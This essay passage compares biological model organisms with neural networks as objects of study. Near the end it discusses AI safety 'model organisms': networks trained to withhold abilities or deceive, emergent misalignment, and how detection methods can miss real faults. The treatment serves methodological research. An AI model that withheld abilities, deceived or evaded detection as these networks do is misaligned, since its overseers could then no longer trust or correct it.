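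The calculation treats kinds as all or nothing, which real kinds rarely are, and assumes that the researcher samples fairly from the whole kind. It also takes $u$ as given, although finding good grounds for it takes most of the effort.

### Common descent

Hodgkin and Huxley had some reason to think that other nerves worked like the squid's. Earlier experiments had shown that changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, mammalian hearts and even algae. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, call this circumstantial evidence. When experiments have shown that many species are roughly alike, a detailed finding from one of them is more likely to hold for the rest.

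Biologists can also appeal to shared ancestry, even when they know very little about the target species. Levy and Currie's example is the colossal squid, which weighs about half a ton and lives so deep that nobody has measured the metabolism of a live one. The biologists Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated its metabolism from smaller squid in the same family. Traits that those relatives share probably came from the family's common ancestor, so the colossal squid probably has them too. After adjusting for size, Rosa and Seibel concluded that the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators in the southern oceans. They inferred that it floats and waits for prey instead of chasing it.

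Phylogenetic inference goes from studied species back to a common ancestor, then forward to a species that hasn't been studied. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* explains why this can work. Evolution gradually modifies what an ancestor already had, and the organism has to survive each change. A trait that two species inherited from a common ancestor can therefore vary less between them than one they evolved separately. Levy and Currie add that evolution is less likely to change a mechanism the more basic it is to an organism's physiology or development.

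Bechtel (2009), in *Generalization and Discovery by Assuming Conserved Mechanisms*, describes how biologists extended an explanation of the body's daily clock from fruit flies to mammals. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer reported mutant flies whose daily rhythm was too short, too long or missing, and traced all three faults to one gene, *period*. Later work showed that the gene's protein, PER, builds up in the cell and then enters the nucleus, for which it needs a partner, TIM. There PER stops its own production by interfering with two other proteins, CLOCK and BMAL1, that switch the gene on. As PER breaks down, production starts again, and the cycle takes about 24 hours.

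Researchers expected mammals to have the same clock as flies, so they looked for mammalian versions of the fly's genes. They found three versions of *period*, and the first mouse protein they compared was about 44 per cent identical to the fly's. Researchers also found the gene for CLOCK in mice before they found it in flies. But some of the parts work differently in mammals. In flies, a protein called CRY responds to light and resets the clock. Early experiments suggested that it did the same in mammals. Later experiments showed that mice lacking both of their CRY proteins had no daily rhythm in constant darkness. If CRY only helped the clock respond to light, these mice should have kept their rhythm.

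| Job in the clock | Fruit fly | Mammal |
|---|---|---|
| Switching *period* on | CLOCK and BMAL1 | CLOCK and BMAL1 |
| Helping PER to switch it off | TIM | CRY |
| Resetting the clock by light | CRY | Melanopsin |

Mammals still make TIM, and when Bechtel wrote, biologists had not settled what it does for their clock, if anything.

A biologist who had studied only flies would have been right to expect that mammals keep time with a protein that stops its own production, but wrong to expect CRY to reset the clock. Bechtel values the assumption of conservation even where it failed. Once researchers found that CRY had TIM's role in mammals, they asked what had replaced CRY in resetting the clock, and this led them to melanopsin. The assumption is therefore a good guide to what to look for next, but weaker support for a claim about a species that nobody will check.

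### Human genes in yeast

Yeast and humans last had a common ancestor about a billion years ago but still share several thousand genes. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* (Kachroo, Vandeloo and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that test whether a shared gene still does the same job by replacing the yeast version with the human one. In a large test from 2015, Kachroo and others at the University of Texas at Austin chose genes that yeast cannot grow without and that have exactly one human counterpart. They disabled each yeast gene and checked whether the human one kept the cells growing.

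The human gene successfully replaced its yeast counterpart in 176 of the 414 cases that could be tested, or 43 per cent. Including results other laboratories had already published raised the figure to 200 of 424, or 47 per cent. By 2022, Kachroo and colleagues counted 386 essential yeast genes that a human gene can replace.

So for someone who knew only that a gene was essential and shared, guessing whether the swap would work was little better than a coin toss. Comparing the sequences helped with very similar or very dissimilar pairs. But most pairs shared 20 to 50 per cent of their amino acids, and in that range similarity predicted little. The group a gene belonged to was a better guide. Of 19 genes in the pathway that makes sterols such as cholesterol, 17 were replaceable. The team also tested 13 genes from three protein complexes, two of which help start the copying of DNA, and none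 of the 13 was replaceable.

These results fit Norton's view well. We can infer little about any one gene from the general fact that yeast and humans have a common ancestor, and more from the local fact that the gene belongs to the sterol pathway. In terms of the calculation above, the sterol pathway is much closer to a uniform kind than the essential genes are as a whole, so one successful swap within it is good evidence about the next gene in the pathway but not about a gene for copying DNA.

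A failed swap does not show that the human gene does a different job. The proteasome, a complex that breaks down unwanted proteins, contains two kinds of ring. The human genes for one ring worked in yeast, but most of those for the other failed. Changing a single amino acid made a human gene from the second ring work, apparently because its protein could then fit with the yeast proteins around it. The test measured only whether yeast grew in a laboratory, so even when a swap succeeds, the human and yeast versions may differ in other ways.

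Even a nearly identical part can have different effects in a different body. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the drug TGN1412, which binds to a receptor on certain immune cells. The outer part of this receptor has the same sequence in humans and in the monkeys used to test the drug. When six volunteers received a five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed harmless in monkeys, they had a catastrophic immune reaction. One suggested explanation is that the human cells responsible for the reaction carry the receptor, while the equivalent monkey cells do not. Shared descent therefore supports claims about components better than claims about how a whole organism will respond to a change in them.

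### Networks with a common ancestor

Levy and Currie regard phylogenetic inference as special to biology, or nearly so. Fine-tuned networks seem to be an exception, because they inherit their parent's weights and then change in small steps. The inference is in one respect easier for them than for the colossal squid, whose ancestor nobody can examine. Developers often publish the parent network, so a researcher can inspect it directly and only has to work out how much the further training changed.

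Researchers can run a similar experiment to the yeast one by replacing an induction head in the fine-tuned network with the corresponding head from its parent, then checking whether the network still continues repeated sequences. The swap would probably fail between networks trained from different seeds, even if their heads did the same job. If McCann is right that such networks differ by a rotation, the transplanted head would read and write in the wrong directions, so it would not fit the rest of the network, just as the human protein did not fit the yeast proteins around it.

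Lines of descent can also be hard to trace. Levy and Currie report that bacteria exchange genes across lineages. Developers similarly average the weights of several networks, or train a new network on the output of an old one. Training on output passes on behaviour but not weights, so descent gives no reason to expect the new network to have the same heads in the same places.

A sample also shows less about the wider kind when its members share an ancestor. Ten networks fine-tuned from one parent, for example, are not independent samples of language models. If all ten have induction heads, that is good evidence that the parent's other descendants have them too, but it is little better than a single case as evidence about language models in general.

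### Common pressures

Networks trained from different seeds inherit nothing from each other, so we need some other reason to expect them to be alike. In biology, many traits evolved separately in response to similar demands. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) mention photoreceptors, which arose independently several times, and detectors for edges at particular angles, which occur in humans, mice and various computational models. The usual explanation is that these detectors are the best way to encode natural images with limited energy.

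An argument from convergence works only if the systems face the same problem, the problem has few good solutions, and evolution or training is likely to find one of them. Darwin's orchids all faced the problem of cross-fertilization, but it has many good solutions because different parts of a flower can serve that purpose.

For language models, developers set the problem when they choose the training data and the objective. Most published models learn to predict the next token of text written by people, which often repeats names and phrases, so the first condition holds fairly well. The second is harder to assess. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions. This rules out many ways of copying a token from earlier in the text, but it allows both the method that relies on a trace and the method that finds the earlier token and moves one position forward. Shared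 pressure is therefore a good reason to expect some component that continues repeated sequences, a weaker reason to expect the two-head circuit, and no reason to expect that circuit in a particular layer.

### One best representation or many

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed a bold version of the convergence argument. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks come closer to one shared way of representing the world as they grow and learn from more data, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as pictures and sentences would be different shadows of one reality. Huh and colleagues reasoned that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger networks are better able to find them, and that training favours simple solutions.

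Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They also gave pictures to image networks and the matching captions to language models, and measured how often the two had the same items as close neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the image networks more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a complete match, and they left open whether the gap was due to noise or real differences.

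Bosch and colleagues offer another explanation of the same similarities. They borrow the biological term "Umwelt", which means the world as a particular kind of organism perceives it. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet light but not red. They hypothesize that a system's representations depend on the constraints it developed under, including its surroundings, senses, goals and resources, and that two systems are alike to the extent that their constraints overlap. For a network, the constraints are its design, training data and objective. Image networks learn from photographs that people took, often sort them into categories that people named, and have designs partly inspired by the brain. Their similarity to each other and to human brains could come from this shared background, and researchers have tested few networks outside it.

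The hypotheses differ most clearly in how they explain differences between systems. If there is one best representation, departures from it should be errors, which Bosch and colleagues take to mean that the departures should look like noise. Bosch and colleagues argue that the differences are instead systematic and often useful. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor to our three, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Most conventionally trained image networks rely on texture to recognize objects, whereas people rely more on shape. Bosch and colleagues also cite recent work in which better performance did not always make networks more like brains, and networks that predicted brain activity well for natural scenes failed on synthetic images. They add that the usual comparisons can hide differences, because researchers fit many adjustable numbers when they map a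 network onto a brain.

The examples from animals are weaker evidence than they look, because the Platonic hypothesis is about what happens as data and capacity grow, and a shrimp has little of either. Bosch and colleagues lean towards thinking that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not represent the world as people do, but nobody has tested this. The findings about networks are more relevant because researchers can compare weaker networks with stronger ones.

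The Umwelt hypothesis has its own weakness, because it counts so many things as constraints that someone can nearly always find one to explain a similarity or difference afterward. Bosch and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to train networks with data, designs and objectives that are much less human-like and see where the similarity ends. One of their own examples also fits the hypothesis badly. They report systematic differences between networks that started from different random parameters, but changing those parameters doesn't change the design, data or objective.

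A researcher generalizing about published language models often doesn't need to settle this dispute. Those models are trained on human text with the same objective and share much of their design, so both hypotheses predict that they will have much in common. The dispute matters more for a network trained on something like whale song, where only the Platonic hypothesis gives much reason to expect the same representations. Both hypotheses also concern how a network's representations are arranged overall. Two networks could place the same words close together and still use different circuits to continue a repeated sentence, so neither hypothesis is enough to support a claim about induction heads.

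### When the details make no difference

Physicists can sometimes project from one system to others without a common origin or a common pressure, by showing that the differences between the systems do not affect the result. *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), by the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, discusses such cases. One is a model fluid made of points that hop around a hexagonal grid and collide by simple rules, which keep the number of points and their total momentum the same. Real molecules do not move this way, but averaged over large enough regions, the points flow as real fluids do, for example by moving fastest down the middle of a pipe.

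Batterman and Rice think that an account of why the grid can explain the flow of water must do more than identify the features that matter and that both share. It mainly needs to show why all the other features do not matter. In some cases physicists can show this with renormalization, a mathematical procedure that repeatedly averages away small-scale detail. Systems that end up alike under the procedure belong to one universality class. If we know that two systems belong to the same class, we can infer the large-scale behaviour of one from the other, however different their small parts are.

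Marc Lange replied in 2015 that belonging to the same class is itself a feature that the grid and the water share, so the account may be no different from the one it was meant to replace. He also pointed out that if shared membership allows the grid to explain the water, it should allow the water to explain the grid, which seems wrong. Both are serious objections to an account of explanation, but they matter less when the account is used for projection. An inference from one member of a class to another can go in either direction, and a proof that some detail is irrelevant supports the inference whether or not the proof counts as an explanation.

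In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of this sort is beginning to emerge for networks. They compare the representations and learning tendencies common to many models with critical phenomena in physics, where renormalization had its best-known successes. However, they expect the theory to describe mainly coarse statistics of training, so it might explain how a network's errors decline with size long before it explains any single head. They also expect it to break down in many small or specially constructed cases. It might therefore not cover the two-layer networks in which researchers worked out the explanation of induction heads.

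A shared architecture already supports some more modest arguments of this type. The two-head circuit needs two layers whatever the seed, the text or the width, so we can tell that one-layer transformers lack it without sampling them. But it is easier to rule a circuit out from the architecture than to show that it must be present, since a network with a hundred layers has room for induction heads even if training produces none.

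Details can also matter unexpectedly. For example, when McCracken and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, the simplest MLPs used every possible frequency, while the other networks used only a handful. A claim that a detail is irrelevant therefore needs either a proof that covers the detail or an experiment that varies it.

### How a component came to be there

In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), the computer scientist Naomi Saphra argues that an explanation of why a network has some component must include how training produced it. Training builds a network gradually, and a structure that helped at an early stage may remain after it has stopped being useful. Saphra compares researchers who study only finished networks, and assume a structure is there because of what it does now, to naturalists who explained animals without evolution.

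A resemblance between proteins can mislead biologists who don't know how the proteins evolved. CRY, a protein in the mammalian clock, closely resembles a plant protein that detects blue light, so researchers at first expected it to detect light in mammals too. It has a different job in the mammalian clock, which makes more sense if its role changed as it evolved.

Training history also bears on whether a component will appear in other networks. Suppose that in one run the induction heads form soon after the network begins to learn from repeated phrases. If this happens from every seed, the shared data and objective look like a good explanation, and they are a reason to expect the heads in the next run. They are a much weaker reason if the heads form only when some chance event happens early in training. The two possibilities can look identical in one finished network, but people who study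 neural networks can tell them apart more easily than biologists could because, as Simon and colleagues point out, they can record every weight and update as a network learns.

Saphra's argument is less convincing for questions about what a component does now. A researcher can switch off a head to establish that it copies tokens, just as Hodgkin and Huxley explained the squid's nerve impulse without saying how squid evolved. But their equations describe how an axon with certain properties behaves, and can't be used to work out which other animals have such axons.

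## Choosing the system to study

Researchers choose a case to study before they know how far its explanation will hold, and convenience plays a large part in the choice. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University, which did much to found modern genetics, collected its first fruit flies from window sills and backyards. The flies were small and bred quickly, so the group could keep many of them and follow many generations. Levy and Currie mention that the flies' seasonal life cycle may also have helped, because it fitted the academic calendar. The group applied its findings to moths, pigeons and cats too, although none of these conveniences is a reason to think that those animals inherit traits as flies do.

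Biologists still weigh many such considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) lists twenty criteria that Michael Dietrich and colleagues drew from scientists' accounts of how they choose organisms. Most concern matters such as supply, cost, ethics, available techniques and support from colleagues. Only two, comparative potential and translational potential, are directly about applying findings to other species or to medicine.

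### Scope and target

In *What's so special about model organisms?* (2011), Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish two ways in which findings from an organism can be general. The organism's representational scope is the range of organisms to which researchers apply the findings. Its representational target is the set of phenomena they use it to study, such as respiration. This kind of target differs from a target case, which is a whole system.

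| Organism | Target | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | Respiration | Mammals |
| Red-eared terrapin | Development of the shell | Turtles |
| Tammar wallaby | Reproduction and development | Kangaroos, and marsupials more generally |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Genetics, development, physiology, evolution and more | Many other animals, often including humans |

Ankeny and Leonelli would call only the roundworm a model organism and the others experimental organisms, which researchers use to answer particular questions. According to their *Model Organisms* (2020), model organisms differ because researchers use them both to learn about many other species (a wide scope) and to study many phenomena (a wide target). For example, biologists found the genes that control programmed cell death in the roundworm and later found corresponding genes in humans. Other researchers use the worm to study nerves,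 ageing or evolution, and each group can use what the others learn. A dog's large genome and slow breeding make it a poor choice for genetics, but it can still be a good choice for studying behaviour or disease.

Ankeny and Leonelli also count shared infrastructure as part of what makes a model organism. Stock centres send out standard strains, databases such as WormBase collect results, and researchers expect one another to share materials and data. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that "worm people" meet to exchange data about their animal, but that there is no comparable community of "pigeon people".

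Infrastructure can help researchers find out how alike a worm and a human are, though it doesn't make them any more alike. A database of worm genes makes it easier to look for counterparts in other species. A technique developed in one organism can also make results from others easier to compare. For example, a method for switching on chosen genes in chosen tissues began in fruit flies and now works in frogs, zebrafish and mice.

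In these accounts, researchers assume the scope, which Ankeny and Leonelli compare to a promissory note. This assumption can be wrong. The roundworm and the fruit fly both turned out to be highly specialized animals, and their genes often differ considerably in sequence from the corresponding mammalian genes.

### Specimens, models and carriers

Levy and Currie see a model organism as a specimen, a member of a wider class from which biologists extrapolate to other members. They contrast it with a theoretical model, which someone constructs to resemble a system in chosen respects. Their example is the mathematician Vito Volterra's work on fish in the Adriatic. Fishing had nearly stopped there during the First World War, and afterwards predators made up a larger share of the fish than before. Volterra described the number of prey $V$ and of predators $P$ with two equations, which in modern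 notation are

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $a$ is how readily predators catch them, $b$ is how efficiently predators turn caught prey into new predators, and $m$ is the predators' death rate. The explanation has three steps.

1. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, and their averages are the values at which neither would change. Setting both equations to zero gives $V = m/(ab)$ and $P = r/a$.
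2. Fishing that removes the same fraction $f$ of each population lowers $r$ to $r - f$ and raises $m$ to $m + f$. The averages become $V = (m+f)/(ab)$ and $P = (r-f)/a$.
3. When fishing stops, $f$ falls to zero. The average number of predators goes up and the average number of prey goes down.

Volterra knew everything in his model because he had put it there, including the unrealistic assumption that prey without predators would multiply forever. To apply his result to the Adriatic, he had to judge whether the sea shared the features of the model that produced it. Morgan's group, by contrast, had not designed the fly and knew little about how it worked. To extend a finding to cats, the group needed evidence, such as common descent, that flies and cats are alike in the relevant ways.

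An organism can also serve as a theoretical model. William Ratcliff and colleagues bred yeast under conditions that favoured larger size, and the yeast evolved into clumps of many cells. They drew a conclusion about how multicellular life can arise, not about yeast or its relatives in particular. To extend it to plants and animals, a biologist has to ask whether their ancestors faced similar pressures, but it hardly matters whether yeast is a typical fungus.

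Ankeny and Leonelli accept that common descent is essential to research on model organisms but deny that it is the only thing that makes these organisms distinctive. They disagree with Levy and Currie less than it seems, because the two accounts mainly answer separate questions. Shared stocks and databases help explain why thousands of people study the same worm, but they give no reason to expect a human cell to work like the worm's. Levy and Currie's account is more useful for justifying that expectation.

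Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025), in *Representing with model organisms*, propose as a compromise that an organism is the carrier of a model, not the model itself. Their example is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, from around 1950, in which water flows through pipes and tanks. Economists interpret the water as money and the tanks as sectors of an economy. The machine also needs a pump, which represents nothing in the economy, so the pump belongs to the carrier and not to the model.

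Their biological example is the ABC model of flower development, which biologists developed by studying thale cress and snapdragons. Three kinds of gene activity, A, B and C, overlap in rings in the developing flower. A alone produces sepals, A with B produces petals, B with C produces stamens, and C alone produces carpels. The model includes these activities and where they occur but leaves out nearly everything else about the plant, including its roots and leaves. On this view, applying the model to roses requires asking whether rose petals form where A and B overlap, not whether thale cress as a whole is like a rose.

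This usefully corrects the idea that one whole organism represents another. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda say less about what justifies extending a finding from thale cress to roses, and they follow Levy and Currie in appealing to relatedness and evolutionary conservation to explain the choice of organism. Their account also requires a "key", a rule that translates features of the model into features of the target. Researchers who extend a finding from one network to another need a key too, for example to decide whether to match layers by number or by relative depth.

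### Exemplars and surrogates

The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes organisms by what they represent. An exemplar represents a wider group it belongs to, as the zebrafish does for vertebrates in studies of embryos. A surrogate replaces one particular system that researchers cannot easily experiment on, which in medicine is usually a human patient.

An exemplar needs evidence that it is typical of its group in the respect that matters, while a surrogate needs evidence that it responds to the treatment as a patient would, even though it can be quite untypical of mammals. Medical researchers often choose surrogates by their symptoms, especially when nobody knows the cause of a disorder. For example, they may study a single measurable trait in a rat, such as poor working memory, instead of trying to reproduce schizophrenia. A drug that improves the rat's memory may fail in patients if their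 memory is poor for another reason.

Ankeny and Leonelli object that model organisms often serve as both exemplars and surrogates, so Bolker's terms do not divide them into two separate groups. This is a good reason to apply the terms to uses rather than to species. The mouse can be an exemplar in a study of how mammals digest fat and a surrogate in a trial of a diabetes drug, and evidence that supports one use may not support the other.

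### Organisms chosen for an unusual trait

In 1929 the physiologist August Krogh wrote that for many problems there is an animal in which biologists can study the problem most conveniently. He had worked on lungs with Christian Bohr, who chose the tortoise because its windpipe divides high in the neck, which makes it easier to study each lung separately. Green, Dietrich, Leonelli and Ankeny call animals chosen in this way Krogh organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that researchers choose a Krogh organism because an unusual trait makes a mechanism accessible, not for its scope or its likeness to other species. They add that researchers usually do not generalize from such organisms.

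Levy and Currie call the squid a central model organism of neurophysiology. Hodgkin and Huxley cautiously generalized from it because of earlier experiments on other species, not because of the width of its axon.

An unusual trait can also limit how far an explanation holds. Many vertebrate axons carry impulses quickly because they have an insulating sheath of myelin. The squid's axon has no sheath and carries them quickly because it is so wide. The width that attracted physiologists therefore goes with a difference in how the impulse travels along the fibre, even though the sodium and potassium flows that produce it are much the same. A researcher who picks a system for an odd feature needs to ask what else is likely to differ because of it.

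Sometimes researchers choose an animal because it lacks the thing they want to understand. Biologists study naked mole rats, which rarely get cancer, to learn what protects them. Ulrich Stegmann has questioned how far such negative models support generalizations, since humans may not have the mechanism that protects the animal. Learning how mole rats resist cancer may suggest a treatment without showing why people lack the same resistance.

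### Standardization

Laboratories breed their organisms to be alike. The Wistar Institute in Philadelphia began to standardize rats in 1906, and the reduced variation made experiments easier to repeat. Most work on a model organism now uses a standard strain. Biologists often call it the "wild type", although laboratories produced it by crossing, selection and sometimes cloning.

A simple calculation shows why standardization makes a result both more repeatable and less representative. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by an amount that differs between strains of mice with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 4 points, while measurements on mice of one strain scatter with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10. A laboratory tests $n$ mice, divided equally among $k$ strains picked at random. As an estimate of the drug's average effect across all strains, its result has a standard error of

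$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

| Mice | Strains | Error for the strains tested | Error for all strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Two laboratories that each test 60 mice of the same strain will usually get similar answers, but both may be far from the average for mice in general. Testing a hundred times as many mice hardly helps, because most of the error comes from using only one strain. Testing 60 mice divided among six strains halves the error.

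The same calculation applies to networks, with prompts in place of mice and separately trained networks in place of strains. Copies of a published network are more alike than any inbred mice because every laboratory downloads the same parameters. Testing one network on sixty thousand prompts can therefore show very precisely what that network does, but it does not reduce the error from studying only one network.

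Some biologists are reintroducing variation into their experiments. Researchers who test treatments on mice have begun to expose them to microbes again, because very clean mice can be a poor guide to human patients. The encyclopedia also describes efforts to let laboratory animals behave more naturally. Nemati argues that these efforts need new standards, such as controlled settings and tracking equipment, which limit what the animals can do. Experimenters still have to choose which kinds of variation to add.

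### The dispute over narrow sampling

There are about nine million species, and the US National Institutes of Health recognized only thirteen as model organisms on its best-known list. The biologist Ralf Sommer points out that each model organism is just one species in its group and that together they do not cover the tree of life. Bolker and Rudolf Raff argue that the selection is biased as well as small, because researchers prefer animals that grow quickly and predictably in a laboratory. They therefore tend to miss species that have complex life cycles or whose bodies develop differently in different surroundings. Levy and Currie accept this criticism, since a bias in choosing specimens restricts the class to which the findings apply.

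Funding may strengthen the bias. An internal NIH study found that applications to work on model organisms succeeded more often than NIH applications in general. But the evidence that a few species are crowding out the rest is mixed. Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen found that the share of articles on other species in the journal *Genetics* had fallen sharply since 1960, to 25 per cent in 2010. Those articles still accounted for 75 per cent of the journal's species diversity, and the total number of species had risen. A study of 817,239 publications by Peirson and colleagues found that use of model organisms fell from 26–28 per cent in the 1980s to 21–22 per cent in the 2010s.

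These figures count publications, so they are only indirectly relevant to scope. A field could study a thousand species without learning how any one mechanism varies if each article dealt with a different mechanism. A few distantly related species might be enough for a mechanism that rarely changes. The critics' case is strongest for fields such as evolutionary developmental biology, where variation between species is the subject.

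In *Reaffirming the value of model organisms in training scientific minds*, Yang and Du (2025) complain that biomedical research increasingly favours human models and dismisses yeast, worms, flies and zebrafish. They defend these organisms because they lead to discoveries and help train young scientists. Either benefit can justify studying a worm, even when the findings apply narrowly.

### Small networks in place of large ones

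Researchers who study small networks to learn about large ones face the same choice between convenience and likeness. Olsson and colleagues used two-layer transformers to study a narrow target, the ability to continue repeated text, with a wide intended scope, transformers of any size. These small transformers were rather like Krogh organisms because they had no MLPs, which let researchers trace what the attention heads did. The missing MLPs might matter, because in a full-sized network an MLP can change or cancel what an induction head adds, and researchers can't learn how often this happens from a network with only attention heads.

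Some small networks are specimens of transformers, in Levy and Currie's sense, and others are closer to theoretical models. A two-layer network trained on ordinary text is an unusual specimen, but still a specimen, because it learned under much the same pressures as larger networks. The networks that add numbers modulo 59 are more like Ratcliff's yeast. Few people care about the task itself, but the networks are useful for showing how training can build a circuit. Before extending such a result to language models, a researcher has to argue that the conditions that produced it, such as a task with one exact rule, also hold for those models.

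Bolker and Raff's complaint also applies to neural networks, because those small enough to analyse completely will lack any component that only forms in large ones. Failing to find a component in a small network is therefore weak evidence that large networks lack it. Finding one is better evidence that large networks have it too, since they usually have room for the same circuit, although they may also have room for a better method. Researchers can learn more from a series of networks that differ only in size than from a single small one, because they can see whether a component becomes more or less important as size increases.

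Gemma, a series of language models from Google, resembles a model organism in Ankeny and Leonelli's fuller sense. The forum post *On model organisms* picks it out as the only clear case among those it considers. Google trained these models in the ordinary way, many people study them, and researchers share tools for them such as Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. The target is wide, because people use the same networks to study many behaviours and components. The breadth of the scope remains an open question. Shared tools make Gemma easier to study, which encourages more studies of it, but even many findings about Gemma are not evidence that another developer's networks are built in the same way.

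### Networks in place of brains and minds

Other researchers use networks in place of animals or people. Some give artificial agents virtual versions of the tests that psychologists give to animals, such as finding a route or remembering a hidden object. Others train image networks under anatomical constraints like those of the eye and use them to predict what cells in the retina and visual cortex will respond to.

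The retina studies have a fairly definite target, and their scope is vertebrate vision. For many other uses, neither the target nor the scope is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Scholte (2018) on the problem that networks share no evolutionary history with the animals they are supposed to represent. A mouse's known relatives are the obvious candidates for sharing its traits, but a network trained to recognize photographs has no animal relatives, so its origin doesn't indicate whether a finding about it should apply to humans, to primates or to anything that sees.

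Hardalupas (2021) concludes that such networks are better classed as Krogh organisms, because they help with particular problems but give no principled basis for projecting results to a definite class of organisms. This fits why researchers like them, since anyone can record every unit in a network and switch off any part of it, which nobody can do with a human brain. But the comparison may be too generous. The squid's axon carries nerve impulses and shares ancestry with the axons of other animals, whereas a network that recognizes faces may use a method that no brain uses.

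For that reason, many of these networks better fit Levy and Currie's description of theoretical models. Researchers have to show, feature by feature, that the network and the brain are alike in the respects that produce the result. Similar constraints, such as a narrow channel between eye and brain, can support the comparison where common descent cannot. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda's distinction also lets a researcher claim that one stage of a network represents one stage of vision and treat the rest as representing nothing, like the pump in the Phillips-Newlyn machine.

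### Networks trained to show a fault

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In 2023, AI safety researchers proposed producing misalignment on purpose, to study it before it arose on its own, and borrowed the name "model organisms" for the networks that would show it. The name now covers several kinds of research. In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward sorts them into three types, which differ in target and scope.

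| Type | How researchers make it | Target | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make the fault as hard as possible to deal with | Whether a safety technique works | Real faults that are no harder to deal with |
| Natural | Change a realistic training process in a plausible way | Whether such training can produce the fault | Training processes like the one they changed |
| Constructed | Train directly for the fault | How networks with the fault behave | Networks that acquire the same fault in other ways |

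A worst-case network does not have to resemble a real one closely. For example, researchers train networks to withhold an ability and then test methods for bringing it out. A method that succeeds on a fault harder than any real one should also succeed on the real ones. This holds only if the fault really is harder. A reader of Ward's post objected that merely hoping so is bad security practice, and the reply was that researchers need good reason to believe it.

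Such a reason is hard to find, because faults do not fall on a single scale of difficulty. Suppose that fine-tuning a network on a few thousand examples of one behaviour leaves a distinctive pattern in its activity, but a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training does not. A method that detects the pattern will do very well on the artificial fault and miss the real one. Researchers can check for this by fine-tuning other networks just as narrowly on something harmless. If the method flags those networks too, it is detecting the fine-tuning rather than the fault.

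Natural model organisms support a more modest claim. Ward's example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a network on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. One well-documented case shows that a fault can arise this way, just as one grey crow shows that crows can be grey, but it does not show how often the fault arises. Another reader of the post noted that such networks can demonstrate that a way of failing exists but can never prove that one does not.

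It is hardest to know how far a finding holds when it comes from a constructed network. *On model organisms* compares such networks to mice bred to have a disease. In the 1910s and 1920s, researchers inbreeding mice found a strain whose females very often developed breast tumours. Breeders have since produced strains with kidney disease, Alzheimer's disease and lupus, or at least conditions that look like them. Mice with cancer are typically young and otherwise healthy, whereas many human patients are old and have weak immune systems. The post argues that networks engineered to deceive have similar oddities and are probably not very representative of networks that came to deceive without anyone intending it.

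The post offers no measurements to support that judgement. Bolker's account of surrogates suggests measuring how a constructed network responds to a treatment, because it stands in for a future network that nobody can yet examine and has to respond as that network would. Two networks may give the same deceptive answers but respond differently to further training if one has a narrow habit learned from a few examples and the other has an aim that affects much of what it does.

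Ward suggests building the same fault into networks by several independent methods and seeing which behaviours the resulting networks share. This is sound, and it resembles testing a drug in several strains of mice. But if every method fine-tunes the same published network on invented documents, a shared behaviour may come from that network or the documents rather than from the fault. Training some of the networks from scratch, or using networks from different developers, would make the agreement more informative.

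The post separates both sorts of engineered fault from what it calls knockouts, where researchers omit part of the training and see what changes. Its examples are networks trained for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, and Talkie, a language model trained only on text written before 1930. A knockout's target, the effect of the omitted training, is clearer than that of an engineered fault. The post suggests reserving the term "model organism" for networks from realistic training and using "pathology model" or "trait model" for those with a deliberate fault.

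Changing the name would discourage one bad inference, though it would not settle how far the findings extend. Biologists can appeal to common descent when they extend a finding from mice to other mammals. But a network in which researchers deliberately planted a fault has a different history from one in which the fault arose by accident. To predict how a treatment would work in the second network, researchers would need to know whether the fault works in the same way in both. Steel calls this sort of comparison comparative process tracing.

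## Carrying a causal claim over to a case that is hard to examine

Some moulds that grow on stored grain and nuts produce aflatoxins, which cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who eat contaminated food also have higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them carry the hepatitis B virus, a major cause of the disease, so the higher rates do not show that aflatoxin is responsible. Researchers could not ethically test this by feeding people aflatoxin, so they had to judge whether people respond to it more like rats or mice. Steel used this case as the main example in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

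### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a causal relation found in one population holds in another unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. It doesn't settle the aflatoxin case, because the results in rats and mice support opposite conclusions. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, adds that the policy rewards ignorance, because someone who knows very little about two populations cannot name any differences between them and so has no reason to doubt the extrapolation.

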